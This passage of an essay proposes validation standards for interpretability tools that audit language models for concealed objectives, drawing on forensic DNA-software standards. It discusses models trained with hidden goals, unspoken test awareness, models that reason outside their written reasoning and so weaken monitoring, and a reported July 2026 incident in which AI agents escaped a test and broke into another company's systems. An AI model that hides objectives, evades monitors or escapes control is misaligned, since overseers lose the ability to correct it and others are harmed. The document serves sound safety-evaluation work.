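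One plausible explanation is that the hidden word leaves a trace in nearly all the activations the oracle trains on, but the trace never helps answer a training question, so the oracle learns to ignore it. A concealed objective could leave a similarly constant trace. An NLA might have the same problem, because the reconstructor can add anything common to all activations even if the explanation doesn't mention it. But Anthropic's NLA for the reward-bias organism, which began as a copy of that organism, still mentioned the invented Oxford paper.

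The experiment also covers only one base model, five common words and artificial secrets, and the researchers didn't repeat the oracle training with different random seeds. It is reason enough to run at least one tool that wasn't trained on the suspect model, though it doesn't show that every tool trained on a suspect model will miss what is hidden in it.

The easiest choice is an oracle trained on an earlier or ordinary version of the model. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses such an oracle to read models' denials of hidden goals, and notes as a drawback that the fine-tuned models' activations differ slightly from those the oracle was trained on. An earlier version also helps only if it lacks the property. If the model acquired an objective in the first stage of training, every later snapshot may have it.

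### Choosing the layer

A tool can also miss a property because it reads the wrong layer. For the reward-bias organism, the NLA just before the middle of the model mentioned reward-model bias, while the NLAs two-thirds of the way through named particular biases but not the general theme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the NLA near the middle on nine prompts, including "What is your hidden goal?" and a request for an omelette recipe. It generally mentioned the theme more during training, with an unexplained spike about halfway through.

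An auditor who read only the later layer might have learned that the model tends to put chocolate in recipes, but not that it had information that this was a documented flaw in reward models. Earlier research had found a feature for the general theme near the middle of the model but not at later layers, so the information may have been missing there or stored in a different form.

This should concern anyone using the four released NLAs, because each reads a single layer about two-thirds of the way through its model. That depth may well be best for other purposes. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) tested a verbalizer at six layers of Qwen3-4B and found that middle-to-late layers scored best, with layer 27 highest. A developer who chose a layer with such a test could easily pick one where the tool misses a concealed objective.

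An auditor of a new model doesn't know where to look, as researchers did in the reward-bias case, and a layer at the same relative depth may hold different information. Reading several layers would help, but it would also create more chances for a false positive. If each of three layers has a false positive rate of 2.5%, flagging a model whenever any layer gives a positive result could raise the rate to as much as 7.5%. The developer has to measure the error rate of the combined rule.

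### When to test again

An auditor should first compare the new model and the planned procedure with the tool's operating range, the conditions under which researchers measured its error rates. If any of the following has changed, some of the testing needs repeating:

| Change | Why it matters | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | The ordinary oracle's sensitivity fell from 94% to 44% between two kinds of fine-tuned model | Build new positive and negative cases from the new model |
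| Layer | Reward-bias explanations appeared near the middle but not later | Run the tool at the new layer on all the test models |
| Tool version | Two NLAs can reconstruct equally well and differ greatly in how many claims are true | Run the new version on all the test models |
| Judge model | The new judge may count different explanations as positive | Regrade the stored explanations from the study |

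The third row draws on the experiment with false descriptions in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*. A new judge takes the least work to test because the explanations already exist. A new target takes the most work because it requires new activations and therefore new test models.

Smaller changes also matter, such as rewording an oracle's question. A tool tested on English conversations may do worse on German ones or on long coding sessions. The developer should keep the test models and stored outputs so that an auditor can repeat the relevant part of the study quickly.

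### What PCAST asks of each examiner and each case

Forensic examiners have the same problem when they apply a published error rate to new evidence. To establish validity as applied, PCAST therefore expects them to keep records others can review and to show that the test samples are relevant to the case. For example, the frequency of a genetic variant in one ethnic group may be wrong for another.

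In an interpretability audit, the auditor must save the exact prompts, explanations and settings, including any readings the auditor ignored. The auditor must also explain why the models in the study resemble the one under investigation. It is not enough that they are all language models, and it may not be enough that they are all light fine-tunes of the same model, as the strict and helpful models show.

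PCAST wants examiners to show their ability through proficiency testing, meaning regular tests on samples with known answers. Testing whether they follow the written procedure doesn't count, because someone can follow every step and still reach the wrong conclusion. The samples have to cover the full range of difficulty found in real cases, since analysing DNA from one person doesn't show that an examiner can analyse a mixture from several.

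PCAST also wants a third party with no stake in the results to oversee these tests, and wants the test problems published afterwards so that others can judge how hard they were. Christopher Czyryca, president of the testing company Collaborative Testing Services, told a meeting in 2015 that "Easy tests are favored by the community." A company that sells audits might likewise prefer to test its auditors on finding a single secret word rather than an objective that seldom affects the model's replies.

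Ideally, examiners wouldn't know which cases are tests. PCAST gives the example of airport security, where officials send weapons and explosives through checkpoints to see how often screeners find them. In 2016 it expected such tests to be widely used within five years, at least in large forensic laboratories, but thought it was too early to require them. Until then, it wanted examiners to tell juries that their test results probably overstated their accuracy because they had known they were being tested.

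### Planting known cases during an audit

Auditors can copy the airport method by mixing cases with known answers into their real work. Suppose a company asks for a check of 200 fine-tuned models, and someone outside the audit team adds ten more that each have a concealed objective and an ordinary-looking name. If the pipeline still had a sensitivity of 70%, it would flag three or fewer of the ten only about 1% of the time, so a count that low would be strong evidence that something had gone wrong. Seven flags would be reassuring, but ten cases are too few to estimate the sensitivity precisely. PCAST likewise says that proficiency tests shouldn't replace the studies that measure a method's error rates.

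When only one model is under suspicion, a colleague can train a known objective into a copy of it and give the auditor both models without saying which is which. This tests the pipeline on activations almost identical to those of the original. If the auditor finds the planted objective, the pipeline can find at least one objective in this model, although one that arose naturally in training may be harder to find.

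Negative cases can't be made from a copy of the suspect model in the same way, because the copy would share any concealed objective the suspect has, and a correct flag would look like a false positive. They have to come from a related model that the auditor has better reason to think is clean.

### Deciding whether to cite the old error rate

In the concealed-objective example, the pipeline had a false positive rate of 2.5% (upper bound 6.3%) and a sensitivity of 70%. Suppose the maker of the 27-billion-parameter model releases a new version, and a bank fine-tunes it for customer service. The pipeline flags the fine-tuned model because six explanations describe an aim of steering customers towards expensive loans. The bank asks how often such flags are wrong.

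The auditor finds that the NLA, the prompts, the layer number and the judge are the same as in the study, but the underlying model is new. Activations shifted from the original version by at most 0.15 in the study's models and by 0.6 in the bank's model. The bank's model is outside the operating range, so the auditor can't cite the 2.5% for it. The auditor has no time for more tests and should report the flag as a lead with an unknown error rate.

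Suppose they do have time. They apply the study's training recipes to the new version, not the bank's model, to make 40 clean models and 20 with concealed objectives. The pipeline flags four of the clean models (10%) and 13 of those with concealed objectives (65%).

If the true false positive rate were still 2.5%, four or more flags among 40 clean models would occur less than 2% of the time. If it were 6.3%, they would occur about 24% of the time. The retest therefore doesn't prove that the pipeline has got worse, since the first study may have underestimated the rate. But the best estimate for the new version is 10%, with an upper bound of 21%. The bound would be higher if models from the same recipe tend to produce the same mistakes.

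This lowers the flag's likelihood ratio from 28 to 6.5. If one model in 100 has a concealed objective, the chance that a flagged model has one falls from 22% to about 6%.

If the pipeline had flagged none of the 40 cases, the upper bound would have been 7.2%. The auditor could then have reported that the retest found no sign of a higher rate, but 40 cases would still have been too few to confirm a rate of 2.5%.

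The auditor also runs an oracle trained on the original version and finds no mention of loans. That is weak evidence against the flag, because nobody has measured how often this oracle misses objectives in the new version. The bank's report should include the oracle's result alongside the six explanations, the new error rates with their bounds, and the number and origin of the test models. It should also state that the NLA read only one layer and that the objectives in the test were artificial.

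## What a validation standard for auditing tools should require

In the bank example, the auditor chose which tests to repeat and what to report. Another auditor, short of time, might have cited the old error rates instead. A validation standard would remove that choice by listing the tests a tool must pass and what happens if it fails. But a badly written standard can make matters worse by giving weak testing an official label. A US standard for DNA software shows how this can happen.

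### The standard for DNA-mixture software

A swab from a crime scene often contains DNA from several people. Since 2009, US laboratories have increasingly used software to interpret such mixtures. An analyst gives the program the data from the swab, a suspect's DNA profile, and an estimate of how many people contributed. The program calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data if the suspect contributed, divided by the probability if an unknown person contributed instead. STRmix is one of the two leading programs, and its developers said in 2025 that laboratories had used it in more than 690,000 cases.

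These programs go through two rounds of testing. The developer does the first, called developmental validation. Each laboratory then does an internal validation, which should establish the range of samples for which the program performs acceptably there. In 2020, the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, which covers both.

In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) compared five internal STRmix validation reports from four laboratories with the standard's requirements and found that all five could count as compliant. They also worked out from the standard and its factsheet what a validation was supposed to achieve, and found that all five fell short of it.

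Laboratories in Palm Beach and Maryland had tested the software without the analyst, giving it the true number of contributors, which an analyst doesn't know in a real case. When a New York City laboratory used its analysts' own estimates, the estimates were too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples, so the program missed several true contributors. A developer who tested an NLA without the auditors who read its explanations would leave out the same kind of error.

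None of the laboratories used their failures to rule out any type of sample. One New York report called its false positives "not a failure of STRmix". A later one argued that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain errors, but nobody had tested whether analysts could. In Maryland, the false positive rate reached 1.3% and the false negative rate 16%, and the laboratory concluded that the program had performed "as expected". Those rates may be acceptable for some purposes, but the laboratory had never stated what it expected, so no result could have counted as a failure.

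The reports also left out details that outsiders would need to check them. For example, they often described the proportions of the test mixtures as "varying" without giving the range. One report stated that people who hadn't contributed got very low or zero likelihood ratios, but it gave no exact values, and its charts showed several false positives.

Jin and colleagues deliberately read every ambiguous requirement in the most permissive way, and an accrediting body might be stricter. Three of the reports were older than the standard, and only Maryland's claimed to follow it. About a hundred such reports probably exist, so a sample of five can't show how common these faults are. Two of the researchers often testify as experts in cases involving this software. Still, the study is good evidence of what the standard's wording allows.

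### How the wording allowed it

ASB 018 marks its requirements with the word "shall", but many of them then ask for very little:

| Wording of the requirement | What a laboratory could do and still comply |
|---|---|
| Studies "shall address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision | Report results without saying which would be acceptable |
| Studies shall "consider the effect of" a wrong number of contributors | Note whether the likelihood ratio rises or falls, without counting errors |
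| The laboratory "shall perform sufficient studies" | Test as few as two samples |
| Samples shall represent "the range of actual casework samples intended for analysis" | Never state that range |

The standard defines validation in terms of "predetermined specifications" but doesn't require laboratories to write any. Validation is supposed to reveal a program's "limitations", but the standard doesn't define the word or require laboratories to list them. It also has separate requirements for accuracy and the analyst's input, so a laboratory can satisfy them with separate experiments and never learn how often an analyst using the program gets a wrong answer.

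The standard is also unclear about who has to do the work. According to a memo at the front of Colorado's report, the software's developer, ESR, submitted the summary and data files for the study. If the developer's staff chose the inputs, the study provides little evidence about the laboratory's own analysts.

Judges can exclude results for falling outside a laboratory's validated range only if the validation study shows where that range ends. Jin and colleagues cite *United States v. Ortiz* (2024) and *United States v. Johnston* (2025), in which federal courts excluded results for this reason. In *United States v. Lewis* (2020), the court admitted some results and excluded others on similar grounds.

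### Three grades of use

The standard set out below for learned interpretability tools is an original proposal, and no standards body has reviewed it. It asks for more evidence when more depends on the tool's readings:

| Grade | How people use the reading | Clauses that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Someone will check it by another method before acting on it | 1, 2 and 9 |
| Supporting evidence | A report cites it alongside other evidence for the same conclusion | All except 7 |
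| Safety evidence | Someone relies on it, or on the absence of a warning, to treat a model as safe | All nine |

A wrong lead usually wastes some work. A false all-clear can lead people to deploy a dangerous model, and nobody may investigate further because the tool found nothing. Sensitivity therefore matters most when a tool's results are used as evidence of safety, but a tool that misses most problems can still supply good leads.

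The grade depends on how people use a reading, whatever the report calls it. If a company describes the tool's readings as leads but releases a model because the tool produced no leads, it has used the tool as safety evidence.

### The nine clauses

Each clause names the minimum evidence, who has to supply it, and what follows if the evidence is missing or the tool fails.

| Clause | Minimum evidence | Who supplies it | What failure entails |
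|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Written claim | The property, target models, settings, expected kinds of case and meaning of each answer, plus the highest acceptable error rates, all dated before testing | The developer, but whoever will rely on the tool sets the error limits | Testing can't begin |
| 2. Baseline controls | The tool's score next to that of the best available model reading only the text, and its score with activations swapped between cases | The developer | Nobody may present a reading as information that only the activations could provide |
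| 3. Degenerate solutions | For an NLA, the share of checkable claims that are false, the amount of copied text, and the results with an independently trained reconstructor | The developer, who also publishes the code and outputs | Reports may not cite the training score or rely on details in the explanations |
| 4. Known answers | Models given the property by at least three training methods, matched models without it, and tests confirming both | An outside organisation, for at least half of the models | The claim shrinks to the kinds of case with confirmed answers |
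| 5. Blind study | A frozen pipeline, auditors like those who will use it, concealed answers, and a record of every assigned case | An outside organisation | The results count only as practice, and the next study needs new cases |
| 6. Error bounds | The full table of results and 95% bounds that allow for related cases, both overall and for each kind of case | The organisation that ran the study | If a bound is worse than the limit, nobody may use the tool for that purpose or under those conditions |
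| 7. Independent repetition | A second study with new cases and a retrained copy of the tool | A group with no ties to the developer or the first study | The tool can't supply safety evidence |
| 8. Retesting | New cases after a change of target model, and the stored cases after any other change | The auditor | The old error rates lapse, and readings count only as leads |
| 9. Reporting | The error rates, bounds and tested range, with every reading the auditor obtained | The auditor | Readers should treat all the findings as leads until the auditor corrects the report |

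Clause 3 has to vary with the type of tool. An SAE doesn't write explanations, so its developer would compare it with versions whose directions stay random, and test whether the names people give its features hold up on new text. The developer of an activation oracle would check how often its answers include information that the activation can't contain.

Under Clause 1, the people who will rely on the tool set the error limits, because a developer could choose limits that the tool is sure to meet. At a company like Anthropic, which builds the tool and the target model and decides on release, an outside reviewer would have to set them. Suppose the reviewer will accept a tool only if it misses at most one concealed objective in ten. The lower 95% bound on sensitivity then has to be at least 90%, which requires testing the tool on 29 independent objectives even if it finds every one. The pipeline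 for finding concealed objectives had a measured sensitivity of 70% and a lower bound of 59%, so this reviewer could not use its results as safety evidence.

Clause 6 is harder to apply to AI models than to DNA. A laboratory can often see that a sample is degraded and decline to analyse it, but an auditor can't see how a model acquired an objective, or whether it has one. Suppose the pipeline's 42 successes consisted of 18 out of 20 models trained on invented documents, 17 out of 20 trained on conversations, and seven out of 20 that acquired the objective during a normal stage of training. Telling auditors not to use the pipeline on the third kind would be useless, because they couldn't recognise those models.

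The proposal therefore treats visible and hidden conditions differently. If the tool fails on a visible condition, such as German text, auditors must not use it there. If it fails on a hidden one, anyone offering safety evidence must report the worst result, here a sensitivity of 35% with a lower bound of about 18%. This rule is harsh because the worst of several small groups will look bad partly by chance. A developer who thinks the figure is unfair can test more models of that kind.

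The DNA reports also show why clause 8 is needed. When Palm Beach validated version 2.6.2 of STRmix, it did not measure how much results varied from run to run. It suggested that its earlier work on version 2.4, together with its other tests of the new version, was enough. That might be reasonable if the relevant code hadn't changed. But when an NLA is retrained, nobody can tell from a list of changes which explanations are affected.

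Clause 9 would require a report on a lead to state that nobody has measured how often such readings are wrong. A report that cites a negative result from the example pipeline could read: "The pipeline did not flag this model. It also failed to flag 18 of 60 test models that had a concealed objective." The clause would ban phrases such as "high accuracy" and "as expected" unless the report gives the figure and the limit set in advance. It would also ban calling a tool "validated" without saying what it was validated for.

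### Where current practice falls

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses, which fits the first grade. They checked each of their case studies with an independent method. An NLA used this way needs little formal validation.

The same researchers also describe detecting unspoken test awareness as a key application of NLAs, and used them for this in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. They conclude that NLAs can identify such awareness, but the tool can't meet clause 4 because nobody has convincing known cases of a model silently believing it is being tested. Under the proposal, a reading of test awareness in a single transcript would remain a lead. The reading about a grader in the Mythos Preview system card would too, although the auditors treated it as evidence about the model's reasoning.

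Lindsey describes more demanding uses. His team at Anthropic wants to catch misbehaviour during training and deployment, investigate its causes and explain them to the public. A monitor that flags transcripts for a person to read supplies leads. If the company stops reading the other transcripts because the monitor didn't flag them, it is treating the absence of a flag as safety evidence. A public explanation of why a model misbehaved needs at least the second grade, because readers outside the company can't check it.

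Companies may move up this scale without meaning to. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor who used to check an NLA's leads against the model's written reasoning may now find nothing relevant there. With less other evidence, the auditor may rely more on the NLA's reading even though it is no better supported than before. Lindsey calls for evaluating these monitoring techniques as well as improving and deploying them.

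The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their "efficacy and limits" as poorly understood. That is a reason to treat most readings as leads to investigate for now.

### What US courts may require

An interpretability reading could also become evidence in court, for instance in a lawsuit over damage caused by an AI agent. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, an expert witness who relies on an AI tool must show that the tool is reliable. The requirement is less clear when someone offers the output without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the US federal rules, gives the example of a witness who ran a facial recognition program but does not know how it works.

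The committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. If AI output would count as expert testimony if it came from a person, the side offering it would have to meet Rule 702's reliability standards. During public comment, some argued that courts should always require an expert to vouch for the AI, while others thought that unbiased validation tests could be enough.

A revised draft is a compromise. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. This preference for explanation suits an NLA poorly, because an expert can explain how developers train one but not how it arrived at a particular sentence. A blind study would better help the court judge how far to trust that sentence, and an expert could present the results.

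The rule has not been adopted. In May 2026, the committee decided not to recommend action on it for the time being. In June, the Standing Committee, which oversees the drafters, sent it back for revision and further study, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since reported that officials are moving towards shelving the judiciary's AI project, partly because they can't agree on how to define AI. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes in an abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), that the proposed rule did not survive public comment and that the gap remains.

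Even if Rule 707 took effect, it would cover only evidence in federal trials. A company could still use an untested tool to decide whether to release a model.

### Objections to a standard

Developers may object that tools and models change faster than anyone can test them. The five STRmix reports cover five versions over about eight years, while AI companies replace their models every few months. Developers can automate much of the retesting by reusing their training recipes and running the pipeline on the new models overnight. But retesting a tool for use as safety evidence would still require training many models. To show that a tool gives false positives at most 5% of the time and misses at most 10% of concealed objectives, a retest needs at least 59 clean models and 29 that each conceal a different objective, even if the tool makes no mistakes. Training 88 versions of a very large model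 could take longer than a company is willing to delay a release. If so, the company can still use the tool to find leads, but it has to base its case for safety on other evidence.

Another objection is that outsiders can't run these studies because they lack access to the activations. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, then investigated on site for six days. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts but could not query the main model. METR found falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

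Outsiders can do some parts of a blind study without a copy of the model. They can design the test cases and hold the answers while the company runs the frozen pipeline on its own computers and an observer checks that staff use the right version. The company would still have to train the test models, and its employees might recognise them. A separate team inside the company could do the training, although this would be less independent than proposed.

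Access can also disappear. OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers could no longer query the model from the July incident. The standard should therefore require a company to keep the target model, the tool and the relevant activations for as long as anyone relies on the audit. Storing every activation of a large model would be impractical, but a company that keeps the model and the transcript can usually recompute the ones it needs.

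Published test cases create a different problem, because developers can tune their tools to them and new AI auditors may learn the answers in training. Keeping all the cases secret would prevent this, but outsiders could not check whether the cases were realistic or correctly labelled, which was one of the faults in the DNA reports. As a reasonable compromise, the outside organisation could test tools on some secret cases for a fixed period and then publish them. It could also compare each tool's results on published and secret cases. If a tool finds 18 of 20 objectives in the published set but only 9 of 20 in an equally difficult secret set, its developer has probably tuned it to the published cases, whether deliberately or not.

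The most serious objection is that a standard may make a weak tool look trustworthy. In *United States v. Anderson* (2023), a federal court found that a DNA program complied with the relevant standards and counted this in favour of admitting its results. Jin and colleagues quote an earlier warning that a court "may not look further than the fact that a standard exists". They also cite research suggesting that incomplete audits can comply with a New York City law requiring bias audits of hiring software.

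Precise wording reduces this risk, but the people who draft a standard are poor judges of whether they have closed every loophole. Jin and colleagues recommend working out the least someone could do to satisfy each requirement. They also want people other than the standard's future users to help write it, such as defence lawyers for a DNA standard. For interpretability tools, these could include critics of the methods and researchers from rival companies.

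The drafters could also test the standard by submitting tools they know to be bad. One could be an ordinary language model that ignores the activations, reads the transcript and writes in the style of an NLA. It should fail clause 2, because its answers wouldn't change when someone swapped the activations. Another could be an NLA that consistently writes "market" for "forest", which should fail clause 3. A third could flag every fine-tuned model, which should fail the matched controls in clause 4. If any of these tools passes, the drafters need to rewrite the standard before a company can use it to defend a real tool.
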